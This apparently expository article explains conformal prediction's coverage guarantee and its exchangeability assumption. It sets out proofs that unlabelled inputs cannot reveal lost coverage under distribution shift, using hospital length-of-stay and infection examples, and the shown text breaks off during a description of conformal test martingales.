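# Detecting violations of conformal prediction's assumptions after deployment

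## What conformal prediction guarantees and what it assumes

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching a margin of error to a model's predictions. It puts an interval around a predicted number, or gives a set of categories instead of a single one. The user chooses an error level in advance, such as 10%, and the interval or set then contains the true answer with probability at least 90%. In their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) trace the method to work by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in 1998 and 1999. The method is appealing largely because it requires so little. The model can be of any kind, even a poor one, the data can follow any distribution, and the 90% guarantee holds for small samples as well as large ones.

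The one remaining condition is that new cases must be exchangeable with the cases on which the user measured the model's errors, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases together is equally likely. This condition can easily fail when a model stays in use for years, because populations, instruments and working practices change. The intervals will still be labelled with the same nominal 90%. Whether an operator can find out that this figure no longer holds depends on what the operator can observe and which of several kinds of failure they are looking for.

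### From 99 errors to an interval

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts, on the day of admission, how many days a patient will stay. The inputs are the patient's age, diagnosis and test results. The label, meaning the true outcome the model tries to predict, is the actual length of stay. Practitioners mostly use a version of conformal prediction called split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002.

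1. The hospital trains the model on one set of past patients and from then on leaves it unchanged.
2. It takes 99 other past patients, the calibration set, and computes for each one the absolute difference between the predicted and the actual stay. Such a number is a nonconformity score: it measures how badly a label fits the model's prediction.
3. It sorts the 99 scores and picks out the 90th smallest. Say this is 2.4 days.
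4. For each new patient it reports the prediction plus or minus 2.4 days. A patient with a predicted stay of 5 days gets the interval from 2.6 to 7.4 days.

For $n$ calibration cases and error level $\alpha$, the position in the sorted list is $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, which here is $0.9\times 100=90$. The formula uses $n+1$ because it also counts the new patient, the hundredth member of the group. At the 90% level, $k$ exceeds $n$ if there are fewer than nine calibration cases, and the method then returns an infinitely wide interval.

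The absolute error is only one possible score. Dividing it by an estimate of how noisy the outcome is for similar patients gives intervals of varying width. In classification, a common score is the negative of the probability that the model assigns to a label. The coverage guarantee is the same for all of these scores, but the choice of score and the quality of the model affect the size of the intervals. *Conformal Prediction*, a review of the theory by Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020), treats this property as efficiency and distinguishes it from validity. With a proper calibration set, a bad model gives wide intervals that still have the guaranteed coverage.

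### Why it works, and where exchangeability enters

The calibration scores are $S_1,\dots,S_{99}$, and the new patient's score is $S_{100}$, which is unknown until the patient leaves hospital. The interval contains the true stay exactly when $S_{100}$ is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores.

$S_{100}$ is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99 scores exactly when it is among the lowest 90 of all 100. This is a fact about sorted lists, so it holds for any numbers.

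If the 100 patients are exchangeable, the new patient's score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. The chance that it holds one of the lowest 90 is therefore 90/100. This is the coverage, the probability that the interval contains the true label. If scores can tie, coverage is at least 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without ties, coverage equals $k/(n+1)$ exactly, which is at most $1/(n+1)$ above the target.

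Exchangeability itself has a short definition. The cases $Z_1,\dots,Z_{n+1}$, each an input with its label, are exchangeable if for every permutation $\sigma$

$$(Z_1,\dots,Z_{n+1})\ \text{ and }\ (Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(n+1)})$$

have the same joint distribution. Shafer and Vovk (2008), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, put it more informally: for any collection of values, all orderings are equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this, and so do draws without replacement from a finite list. Independence is not necessary. Two yes-or-no variables that disagree with probability 3/4, each way round being equally likely, depend on each other and are still exchangeable.

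Dependence can also break exchangeability, even when the population does not change. Barber's tutorial slides, *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction*, give the standard example of a stationary time series with dependence. Every observation in such a series has the same distribution, but neighbouring observations resemble each other more than distant ones do, so a shuffled copy looks different from the original. Hospital admissions during an influenza wave are dependent in this way.

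Two features of the proof matter for monitoring exchangeability. First, the rank argument doesn't involve the training data. Once training is over, the model is a fixed function, and only the calibration set and the new cases have to be exchangeable with each other. A hospital can train its model abroad and calibrate it on local patients without violating this assumption. Second, exchangeability is sufficient for coverage but not necessary. Coverage requires only that the new score fall among the lowest 90 ranks at least 90% of the time, and many non-exchangeable sequences meet that requirement, some by a wide margin.

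### What the 90% is an average over

The probability in the guarantee is over the random draws of both the calibration set and the new patient. But the hospital draws its calibration set only once and uses it for every new patient.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent draws from one distribution and scores without ties, the long-run coverage of intervals built from one calibration sample follows a Beta distribution with parameters $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ and $\alpha(n+1)$. With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the parameters are 90 and 10. The mean coverage is then 90%, and the variance, $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$, gives a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A hospital whose intervals cover 87% of patients year after year may therefore just have had ordinary bad luck in its calibration sample. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point. If the data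 are exchangeable but not independent, coverage is not guaranteed to concentrate around 90%, however large the calibration set.

Coverage is also an average over patients. Suppose that 80% of the hospital's patients come for planned operations and 20% as emergencies, and that the margin of 2.4 days covers 95% of planned stays and 70% of emergency stays. Average coverage is $0.8\times 95\%+0.2\times 70\%=90\%$, which meets the target exactly, but 30% of emergency stays fall outside their intervals. Coverage within a group is called group coverage. The hospital can correct poor group coverage by setting a separate margin from each group's sorted scores, provided that it chose the groups beforehand and has enough calibration cases in each.

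Without further assumptions, no procedure can guarantee coverage for each individual patient and still give useful intervals. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for continuous inputs, where every exact input value has probability zero. They show that any procedure guaranteeing 90% coverage at every input value, for every distribution, must return an infinitely long interval with probability at least 90%. The proof changes the true distribution by adding a tiny chance of a patient with one particular input value and an extreme length of stay. The available data would almost certainly look the same either way, so the procedure can't tell whether such a patient is possible and must cover the extreme length of stay regardless. The same argument applies to every other conceivable case.

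Shafer and Vovk explain the limit in terms of betting. The stated confidence applies to the method before anyone has seen the data, and it may not be the right betting odds for a particular interval afterward. In their clearest example, which has only two possible labels, the method sometimes returns both, so the set is certainly right, and sometimes returns the empty set, which is certainly wrong. Both outcomes are consistent with the method being right at the stated rate in the long run.

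### Three ways for the population to change

The most familiar violations of exchangeability are shifts, in which new cases come from a different distribution than the calibration cases. For example, a second model at the same hospital predicts whether a patient has a certain infection based only on whether the patient has a fever. In the calibration period, 5% of patients have the infection. Fever occurs in 80% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected patients, so 13.5% of all patients have a fever, and about 30% of patients with a fever are infected.

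Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of labels given the input stays the same. For example, the hospital takes over a fever clinic and the share of patients with fever doubles, but a patient with a fever still has a 30% chance of infection.

Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, consider this the reasonable model when diseases cause symptoms, and give the example of a classifier used during a pandemic. Label shift can change both how common an input is and how likely each label is given that input. If the share of hospital patients who are infected rises from 5% to 30%, while fever stays as common as before among infected patients and among uninfected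 ones, the share of patients with fever rises from 13.5% to 31%. The chance that a feverish patient is infected rises from 30% to 77%.

Concept shift is any change in the distribution of labels given the input, so the pandemic is a special case. It is hardest to detect when the distribution of inputs stays the same. For example, the infection could recede while a harmless virus that also causes fever spreads just fast enough to keep the share of feverish patients at 13.5%. The intake would look identical, but a patient with a fever would be less likely to have the infection.

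How much a shift reduces coverage depends on where the model's errors lie. If the hospital in the length-of-stay example closes some of its operating theatres, so that planned and emergency patients now arrive in equal numbers, coverage drops from 90% to $0.5\times95\%+0.5\times70\%=82.5\%$, even though the relation between inputs and length of stay is unchanged for each kind of patient. In a three-class simulation repeated 1,000 times, Podkopaev and Ramdas changed the class proportions from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%. Ordinary conformal sets missed their coverage target on the shifted data, even though the classifier was the best possible one for the original proportions. They found a similar loss on a real wine-quality dataset resampled to new class proportions.

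### Weighted conformal prediction

When the operator knows how the inputs have changed, a correction exists. Let $r(x)$ be the density ratio, that is, how much more probable input $x$ is in deployment than in calibration. Weighted conformal prediction gives calibration case $i$ the weight

$$w_i=\frac{r(X_i)}{r(X_1)+\dots+r(X_n)+r(X_{n+1})},$$

and replaces the 90th smallest score by a weighted counterpart, the smallest number $t$ for which the calibration cases with $S_i\le t$ carry a total weight of at least $1-\alpha$. If the inputs have not changed, $r$ equals 1 everywhere, each weight is $1/(n+1)$, and the ordinary procedure comes back.

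For the hospital where emergencies now make up half of intake, the ratio is $0.5/0.8=0.625$ for a planned patient and $0.5/0.2=2.5$ for an emergency. Each emergency in the calibration set therefore counts four times as much as each planned patient, which gives the large errors more weight and widens the margin. The proof is similar to the earlier one, except that, given the unordered collection of $n+1$ cases, the new case is no longer equally likely to be any one of them. The probability that it is a particular case is that case's weight, and the rank argument holds with these weights in place of $1/(n+1)$.

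This correction relies on two assumptions that ordinary conformal prediction does not make separately. One is that the distribution of labels given the inputs has not changed. If the hospital had also changed how it treats emergency patients, it would be wrong to count their old errors four times, because those errors would no longer be representative.

The other assumption is that the density ratio is known and finite. The ratio is infinite for inputs that the calibration population could never have produced, such as children in a hospital that used to admit only adults, and there are then no such calibration cases to reweight. A large but finite ratio causes a milder problem. If the new patient's own weight exceeds $\alpha$, the weights of the calibration cases sum to less than $1-\alpha$, and the interval becomes infinite.

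Knowing the ratio is even harder. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that the true weights are never known exactly in applications, so practitioners estimate them from unlabelled deployment data. The guarantee then holds only as the estimates converge, rather than for a finite sample. They study the corresponding correction for label shift, in which the weights depend on the label and each candidate label gets its own threshold. In their wine experiment, coverage was close to the target with the true weights and slightly worse with estimated ones. The correction for label shift also assumes that the distribution of inputs given each label has not changed, which appears untestable.

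Angelopoulos and colleagues state a general theorem that uses a ratio for inputs and labels jointly, so it would also handle concept shift. They add that the theorem is useful only where someone can estimate that ratio, and that this is feasible mainly under covariate shift and label shift.

### What an operator gets to see

Conformal prediction was first developed for a setting, described by Shafer and Vovk, in which the operator learns each label before making the next prediction. The operator therefore always has an up-to-date record of which prediction sets contained the true label. Few deployed systems receive labels this quickly, though short-term forecasts of electricity demand come close.

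More often the labels arrive late. The hospital learns a patient's length of stay only at discharge, and by then it has made predictions for everyone admitted since. The delay can also bias the available labels. Two weeks after a change in practice, the only labels for patients admitted since the change come from stays of under two weeks. Long stays, which may be the ones the model gets wrong, are missing.

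In other systems, labels arrive for only some cases. Doctors order a laboratory test only for patients who seem ill, so the infection model is never scored on the rest. Coverage among tested patients can differ from coverage among all patients, and the difference disappears only if doctors choose whom to test at random or if the operator knows the probability of testing and can correct for it. Some systems provide no labels at all, because nobody checks the predictions or the outcome is years away. The operator then has only the new inputs and the model's outputs.

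### Changed inputs, failed exchangeability, lost coverage

In monitoring, "drift" can mean that the inputs have changed, that exchangeability has failed, or that coverage has fallen below its target. If the distribution of inputs differs between calibration and deployment, exchangeability has failed, because exchangeable cases all share one distribution. Exchangeability has also failed if coverage, averaged over calibration draws, is below target, because the theorem guarantees the target coverage when exchangeability holds. But a change in the inputs and a loss of coverage can each occur without the other, as the length-of-stay model shows.

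| What happens at the hospital | Inputs changed? | Exchangeability failed? | Coverage below 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned patients rise from 80% to 95% of the intake | Yes | Yes | No, it rises to about 94% |
| Planned patients fall from 80% to 50% of the intake | Yes | Yes | Yes, 82.5% |
| The same kinds of patients arrive, but a new policy sends most home three days earlier than the model expects | No | Yes | Yes |
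| The same kinds of patients arrive, and stays become more predictable | No | Yes | No |

An alarm based on the inputs would go off in the first case, where coverage has improved, but not in the third, where most patients now fall outside their intervals. There is a proof that, beyond this example too, the inputs alone cannot determine whether coverage holds. An alarm for violations of exchangeability would be correct in all four rows but a nuisance in two of them. Only a change that pushes coverage below its target is a harmful shift, and for most operators that is the kind that warrants an alarm.

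### Tests, false alarms and power

A test is a rule for deciding from data whether to raise an alarm. Its null hypothesis describes the conditions under which it should not raise one. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that it raises an alarm when the null hypothesis is true, and its power is the probability that it raises one when the null hypothesis is false in some specified way.

Conformal prediction already contains a small test of exchangeability. Once the new patient's label is in, the conformal p-value is

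$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i\le n: S_i\ge S_{n+1}\}}{n+1},$$

the share of the 100 scores that are at least as large as the new one. Under exchangeability the chance that $p\le\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The interval misses the label exactly when $p\le\alpha$, so every miss is formally a rejection of exchangeability with a false-alarm rate of 10%. A single miss is weak evidence, obviously, and a useful test has to pool many cases.

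A monitor could check the next 100 patients and raise an alarm if 16 or more have outcomes outside their intervals. If we assume for now that the patients are independent and that the true coverage of the finished intervals started at exactly 90%, the false-alarm rate is about 4%. The rule detects a drop to 80% coverage with probability 87%, and a drop to 85% with probability 43%. Power depends on both the test and the alternative, so a monitor that reliably detects large losses of coverage may detect moderate ones only about half the time.

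The assumption about starting coverage affects the false alarm rate. With 99 calibration cases, true coverage could easily be 87% by chance, and the rule would then raise an alarm more than a fifth of the time even though nothing has changed since calibration. A test of exchangeability has to allow for this noise in the calibration set. A test whose null hypothesis is "coverage is at least 90%" would be correct to reject it, because coverage really is below 90%. Repeated testing also increases the number of false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate produces about 18 a year without any change. Conformal test martingales, a kind of running bet against exchangeability, are meant to solve this problem.

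A low false-alarm rate is easy to achieve by itself. A rule that ignores the data and raises an alarm at random 5% of the time has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and its power against every alternative is also 5%. Barber raises a related worry about checking assumptions in general, which is that a test may be guaranteed to detect violations only under assumptions of its own. Calling a change undetectable means that no test with a 5% false-alarm rate has power above 5% against it, however much data the test uses.

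## Proofs that inputs alone cannot show whether coverage holds

A monitor without labels can compare the new inputs and the model's outputs with those from the calibration period and, with enough cases, detect many kinds of change. But a short proof shows that, without some further assumption, no such comparison can establish whether the intervals still contain the true label 90% of the time.

### The two-worlds argument

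Two worlds are possible for the length-of-stay model after deployment. The same kinds of patients arrive in both, so the inputs have the same distribution. In World A, the hospital treats and discharges patients as it did during the calibration period, and coverage is 90%. In World B, something has changed how long patients stay, and coverage is lower.

A monitor takes the calibration set, the model and the inputs of the $n$ newest patients, and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Everything it takes in has the same distribution in both worlds, so its decision does too:

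$$P_A(\text{alarm})=P_B(\text{alarm}).$$

The left side is the monitor's false-alarm rate and the right side is its power. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore has 5% power against the change in World B, the same as raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

The proof doesn't depend on what the monitor computes, so it applies to every possible monitor. The model's predictions, its confidence and the widths of its intervals are all functions of the inputs and the calibration set, so a monitor that also uses them still can't tell the two worlds apart. More patients don't help either, because the two sides are equal for every $n$. For a monitor that runs daily, the date of the first alarm has the same distribution in both worlds. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this proof for image classifiers.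 It shows that if the two worlds are equally likely beforehand, any rule that guesses the current one from unlabelled images is wrong half the time.

The loss of coverage can be large. Suppose that the model's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the patient's inputs. With a large calibration set, the 90% margin is then $1.645\sigma$. In World B the standard deviation doubles to $2\sigma$, so the same margin reaches only 0.82 standard deviations on either side of the prediction, and coverage is

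$$2\Phi(0.8225)-1\approx 0.59,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The patients' ages, diagnoses and test results have the same distribution as before, and so do the predictions. With labels, this failure would be hard to miss. About 41 of every 100 patients would have stays outside their intervals, and the earlier rule that raises an alarm at 16 misses in 100 would do so almost every time.

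The same argument works for any coverage, not just 59%. If the intervals are finite, then for any number $c$ between 0 and 1, there is a world with the same inputs in which every patient's stay falls inside its interval with probability $c$, so inputs alone put no limits on coverage. Classification is a small exception, because a set that contains every possible label is always right and an empty set is always wrong. If 8% of the sets are full and 2% are empty, coverage must lie between 8% and 98%, and the range cannot be narrowed further from the inputs alone.

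### When the inputs change as well

In World B the inputs stayed the same, so monitoring them could not reveal that exchangeability had failed. Often the inputs do change. If the hospital closes some operating theatres and emergencies rise from 20% to 50% of the intake, a monitor with data from enough patients will detect the change. Its operator can then correctly conclude that exchangeability has failed, but still doesn't know how the change affects coverage.

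The earlier figure of 82.5% for this hospital assumed that the margin still covers 95% of planned stays and 70% of emergency stays. But the closure may free staff, who then discharge emergency patients on a more regular schedule, so that the margin covers 95% of those stays too and overall coverage is 95%. Alternatively, the emergency wards may be overwhelmed, so that the margin covers only 40% of emergency stays and overall coverage falls to 67.5%. The intake is the same mixture in all three cases, so an input monitor raises its alarm equally often in each. The two-worlds argument applies as before, with the new distribution of inputs in both worlds.

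Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, separate the measurable part of the problem from the rest. For a classifier $h$ with two possible labels, they prove that the error in deployment satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le \varepsilon_S(h)+d_1(D_S,D_T)+\min\{E_S|f_S-f_T|,\;E_T|f_S-f_T|\}.$$

$S$ is the source, where the labelled data come from, and $T$ is the target, where the model is in use. The first term on the right is the error on source data. The second measures the distance between the two distributions of inputs. The third measures how much the relation between inputs and labels has changed, where $f_S(x)$ and $f_T(x)$ are the probabilities of label 1 given input $x$ in the source and in the target. This change is averaged over source or target inputs, whichever gives the smaller value.

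Finite samples generally don't allow an accurate estimate of the second term, so the paper also gives a version with a coarser distance that unlabelled samples can estimate. To estimate it, one trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier does, the larger the distance. Many input monitors do something similar. The last term in this version is the combined error, on source and target, of the best single classifier for both. Nobody can estimate this term without target labels, and the paper treats the case where it is small as the relevant one. In the example of doubled noise, the distance between the inputs is zero and all the damage comes from a change in the labels. Conversely, a large distance doesn't prove damage, because the inequality gives only an upper bound on the error.

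### One fever count and two coverage rates

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) examine when a classifier's accuracy can be determined from unlabelled data. They assume the operator knows exactly the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the source and the distribution of inputs in the target. They prove that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about the shift, leaves only one possible distribution of labels given inputs in the target (Proposition 1).

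If only one distribution is possible, the operator can calculate the accuracy from it. For the converse, suppose two remain possible, and consider a classifier that predicts the label less probable under the first than under the second wherever the two disagree. Its error rate is higher under the first distribution, but everything the operator knows is the same in both cases. The proof chooses the classifier to suit the pair, so a particular classifier could happen to have the same accuracy under both. Accuracy is also the coverage of a prediction set that contains only the predicted label, so the result also applies to such sets.

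Their main example has two classes and a single measurement, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 around a different mean in each class. If the means are −1 and +1 and the first class makes up 90% of the source, the best cut-off is about 1.10, and the classifier errs on 7.0% of source cases. In the target, the measurements follow an equal mixture of the two normal distributions. The error rate there is 13.7% if the shift is covariate shift and 27.9% if it is label shift.

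The two answers differ because the assumptions imply different labels for the same measurements. Under label shift, half of the target cases belong to the second class, and the classifier gets more than half of those wrong because they fall below the cut-off. Under covariate shift, a measurement near zero comes from the first class nine times out of ten, as in the source, so fewer of the cases below the cut-off are errors. Garg and colleagues state that the two error rates differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. If the classes are equally common in the source and the cut-off lies halfway between the means, both assumptions give an error rate of 15.9% because the example is symmetric.

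The same ambiguity arises with conformal sets built from the infection model. In the calibration period, about 30% of patients with a fever are infected, against about 1% of the others, so "not infected" is the more probable label for every patient. If the target coverage is 90% and the nonconformity score is the negative of a label's probability, conformal prediction gives every patient the set containing only "not infected", which is the correct label for 95% of them.

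Now the share of patients with a fever rises from 13.5% to 31%.

- Under label shift, fever still occurs in 80% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected ones. The infected share $\pi$ must satisfy $0.8\pi+0.1(1-\pi)=0.31$, so it is 30%, and coverage has fallen to 70%.
- Under covariate shift, the chance of infection is unchanged for patients with a fever and for patients without one. The infected share is $0.31\times 29.6\%+0.69\times 1.2\%$, or about 10%, and coverage is about 90%.

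The same fever count is consistent with intervals that miss at exactly the target rate and with intervals that miss three times as often. An estimator that is right under one assumption must therefore be wrong under the other. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this limitation applies to their method for estimating accuracy from a model's confidence, even though it did well in their experiments.

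### Older results on domain adaptation

The idea is older than research on monitoring conformal prediction. Domain adaptation studies how to learn from labelled source data when the model will be used on a different target population, from which only unlabelled data are available. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that assuming covariate shift is not enough to guarantee successful adaptation, even if the input distributions are also similar in the coarse sense above.

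One of their examples uses twelve evenly spaced points on a line. Every second point belongs to the source and has label 0, while the points in between belong to the target and have label 1. No input occurs in both populations, so no input's label changes between them, and the covariate shift assumption holds. Any comparison based on counting the points in an interval also shows little difference between the two sets of inputs, and the difference shrinks with the spacing. Yet a threshold classifier that is perfect on the source gets at least five of the six target points wrong.

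Ben-David and colleagues point out that this example does not require an infinite density ratio. The ratio is infinite where the source has no data, but giving each missing point a tiny probability makes it finite without changing the phenomenon. An operator who knew both populations perfectly could then calculate the error, but a source sample of ordinary size would almost never contain the points that matter. Ben-David and colleagues also show that reweighting the source data to match the target inputs, the idea behind weighted conformal prediction, can greatly help on one task and badly harm on another when the available data do not distinguish the two.

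These theorems concern learning a good classifier, which is harder than checking a fixed one. Weighted conformal prediction keeps its guarantee under covariate shift if the operator knows the density ratio, but it is difficult to learn enough about the ratio and to have calibration cases where the target inputs fall. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions the total sample size needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. So even if coverage is identifiable in principle under covariate shift, a realistic amount of data may not be enough to determine it.

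### The cost of being valid in every world

An operator who can't tell the worlds apart could choose intervals that are valid in all of them. In the example with normal errors, a fixed margin that covers at least 90% of stays in both worlds must be at least $3.29\sigma$. That is twice the margin World A requires, and it would cover 99.9% of stays there. If the noise might have grown tenfold, the margin must be ten times the one World A requires. If there is no limit on how much the noise might have grown, no finite margin guarantees 90% coverage.

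In a July 2026 preprint, *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues prove a general version of this for classification. They require 90% coverage within each class, which is stricter than 90% on average. Their Proposition 2 applies to any rule that uses labelled source data and target inputs but no target labels. They construct two scenarios that such a rule cannot distinguish, and show that if the rule is valid in both, its prediction sets must be larger than necessary in one of them.

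For example, of every 100 chest X-rays, 10 have an unusual appearance that the model considers a poor match for tuberculosis. Another 10 look typical and do come from patients with tuberculosis. The images are the same in both worlds, but none of the 10 unusual X-rays show tuberculosis in the first world and all of them do in the second.

In the second world there are 20 patients with tuberculosis, and the sets must include the disease for 18 of them. Even if the rule includes it for all 10 typical cases, it must also include it for 8 of the 10 unusual ones. Because the rule can't distinguish the worlds, it does the same in the first, where those 8 inclusions serve no purpose. The average set is then at least 0.08 labels larger than the first world requires. In the paper's notation, $m$ is the share of unusual inputs and $\theta$ is the share of the class that has unusual inputs in the second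 world. The extra size is at least

$$\beta=\frac{m(\theta-\alpha)}{\theta},$$

which here is $0.10\times(0.5-0.1)/0.5=0.08$.

Choosing sets partly at random doesn't avoid this increase in set size, because the random choices also have the same distribution in both worlds. The increase in the example is modest because the two worlds differ in only one tenth of the X-rays.

Han and colleagues point out that validity alone requires no target labels, because a rule that returns every label for every patient is valid in every possible world, though useless. The proposition shows only that, without target labels, no rule can be valid in all worlds and also return sets as small as each world permits. Labels from the target population remove the ambiguity, and much of their paper concerns how many an operator needs.

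### What an assumption adds

The two-worlds argument and the proposition of Han and colleagues allow the distribution of labels given the inputs to change in any way. An assumption that excludes some of the possible worlds can make coverage identifiable or at least confine it to a range. The infection model with 31% fever illustrates how much the conclusion about coverage depends on which assumption is chosen.

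| What the operator assumes | Coverage of the set "not infected" |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the labels | Anywhere from 0% to 100% |
| Covariate shift | About 90% |
| Label shift | 70% |
| The chance of infection, with or without fever, has moved by at most 5 percentage points | About 85% to 92% |

All four rows use the same observations, so only knowledge of how the data arise can justify preferring one to another. Label shift is plausible if the infection is spreading and its symptoms have not changed. Covariate shift is plausible if the hospital has taken over a fever clinic whose patients are like its own feverish patients. The last row is more cautious, but no amount of unlabelled data can justify choosing 5 points over 20. With 20 points, the range would run from about 70% to 97%.

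Assuming covariate shift determines coverage only if the density ratio is finite, and assuming label shift does so only if the classes produce sufficiently different inputs. For example, if fever were equally common among infected and uninfected patients, the share of patients with a fever would be the same for every infection rate, so the equation for $\pi$ would have no unique solution.

Inputs can sometimes rule out an assumption. If 85% of patients had a fever, label shift alone could not explain it, because fever occurs in only 80% of infected patients and 10% of the others. But any share between 10% and 80% is consistent with label shift, whether or not label shift occurred. Inputs alone cannot disprove that the chance of infection given fever is unchanged, so testing that claim requires labels.

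*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) tests hypotheses about labels by combining a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones. Under label shift, the distribution of inputs is a mixture of fixed class distributions weighted by the label frequencies. A change in the distribution of inputs must then come from a change in those frequencies, so unlabelled cases can provide evidence about labels. This inference fails without the label shift assumption. To test for a change in the labels given the inputs, the paper instead assumes that the distribution of inputs is fixed, so the evidence must originate in the labelled cases.

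### Whether the worst cases are contrived

One possible objection to impossibility proofs is that they rely on situations that rarely occur in practice. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) starts from a version of this objection, noting that many models work well on populations quite different from their training data, while worst-case theory rarely guarantees high accuracy there. The paper replaces the worst case with an assumption that some representation of the inputs places target cases near source cases and preserves the correct label.

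They illustrate this with points in a plane, where the learner knows that either the horizontal or the vertical coordinate is the right representation. In one case, the labelled source data identify the right coordinate because the other predicts the source labels poorly. In a second case, both coordinates predict the source labels well, but the unlabelled target points lie close to the source points in only one of them. Unlabelled data can therefore identify the right coordinate, even when the target lies in a region where the source had no data. In a third case, both coordinates fit all the available data equally well but imply opposite labels for the target, so only target labels can show which is correct.

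This shows that unlabelled data can sometimes be informative. It does not refute the two-worlds argument, because the assumption excludes worlds in which the same input gets a new label. Whether an operator may exclude those worlds depends on whether such a change could happen in the system.

Ordinary events can change the labels without changing the inputs. A new strain of a virus may cause the same fever and test results on admission but keep patients in hospital twice as long. A hospital may change its discharge policy. Lamaakal and colleagues give examples from image recognition in which the photographs can stay the same. A factory may revise its tolerance for defects, so that a component that looks the same now counts as acceptable, or biologists may split one species into several.

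A faulty sensor can do the same to recorded labels. Suppose a model predicts the temperature in a furnace from its fuel and air settings, and the thermometer that supplies the labels begins to fail. If the errors are normal and the readings now scatter twice as widely around the predictions, the intervals cover about 59% of readings instead of 90%, even though the settings have not changed. The intervals may still cover the actual temperature 90% of the time, so an operator who did receive the readings would need to check the thermometer before blaming the model.

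The inputs in such cases will rarely be exactly the same as before. A new strain might make patients slightly older on average, for example, but the proof still works with small changes to the bound. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For $n$ independent patients, the power of any input monitor exceeds its false-alarm rate by at most $n\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.0001 and the monitor uses 1,000 patients, a 5% false-alarm rate allows at most 15% power. Over a longer period the monitor may detect the difference, but this would show only that patients are slightly older, not what has happened to their stays.

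Experiments with real data suggest that the ambiguity also arises in practice. Han and colleagues applied ordinary conformal calibration with a 90% target to several shifts. Average coverage was 97% when an image classifier calibrated on sketches moved to real images, and 50% when a system for recognising human actions moved to a dataset recorded with different sensors. They found nothing in the thresholds from the source data that an operator could have used to predict whether calibrating each class separately would help. They add that this is consistent with their theorem but doesn't prove it.

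The argument is weakest where the outcome soon affects the inputs. Forecasts of electricity demand often use the previous day's demand, which is yesterday's label, as an input. If the furnace model took recent thermometer readings as inputs, the fault would appear there too. Longer hospital stays fill beds, so the change would eventually appear in the inputs of a model that uses bed occupancy. A monitor of such inputs is using labels that have arrived late or in aggregate.

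Operators can also learn about a change from outside the data stream. A hospital knows when it has revised its discharge policy, and a factory has a record of its new tolerances. Lamaakal and colleagues therefore design their system to receive a description of the revised definitions and a few examples labelled under them. An announced policy change can justify recalibration even when no analysis of the admissions data could. A new viral strain arrives without an announcement, and the first sign of it may be patients staying in hospital longer than the model predicted.

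## How tests detect a change when labels arrive

Once labels arrive, the two-worlds argument no longer applies, and an operator can detect a fall in coverage by counting misses. It is hard to do this quickly and still raise few false alarms when the operator checks after every patient for years. Statisticians have two main approaches. One is to bet against exchangeability, using the conformal p-value of each new case. The other is to track the miss rate, the share of labels that fall outside their intervals.

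### Why conformal p-values are independent

The p-value defined earlier compares each new patient with the same 99 calibration patients. To test a long sequence, the operator instead adds each new case to the comparison group once its label is known. The $n$th p-value is then

$$p_n=\frac{\#\{i\le n:S_i>S_n\}+\theta_n\,\#\{i\le n:S_i=S_n\}}{n},$$

where $\theta_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 7 of the 99 earlier scores exceed the 100th and none equals it, the p-value is a random number between 0.07 and 0.08.

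Under exchangeability these p-values are independent and uniform, meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2020) builds its review of online tests on this result. The proof works backwards in time. If 101 scores are written on cards and shuffled, the last card is equally likely to have any of the 101 ranks, so $p_{101}$ is uniform. Whichever card that was, the other 100 are still in random order, so the 100th card is equally likely to have any rank among them. This makes $p_{100}$ uniform whatever the value of $p_{101}$, so the two are independent. The same argument applies to each earlier card.

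With a fixed calibration set, each p-value is still valid by itself, but the p-values are not independent. If the 99 calibration patients have unusually small errors, small p-values will be too common among later patients. A bettor who noticed this could win steadily even though nothing had changed.

### Betting against uniform p-values

A conformal test martingale is the wealth of an imaginary bettor who starts with 1 and bets that the p-values are not uniform.

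1. Before each label arrives, the bettor chooses a betting function $f$ on the interval from 0 to 1. It must never be negative, and its average over the interval must be 1. The choice may depend on earlier p-values.
2. The label arrives, and the operator computes $p_n$.
3. The bettor's wealth becomes $W_n=W_{n-1}\times f(p_n)$.
4. The operator raises an alarm if the wealth has reached a threshold, such as 100.

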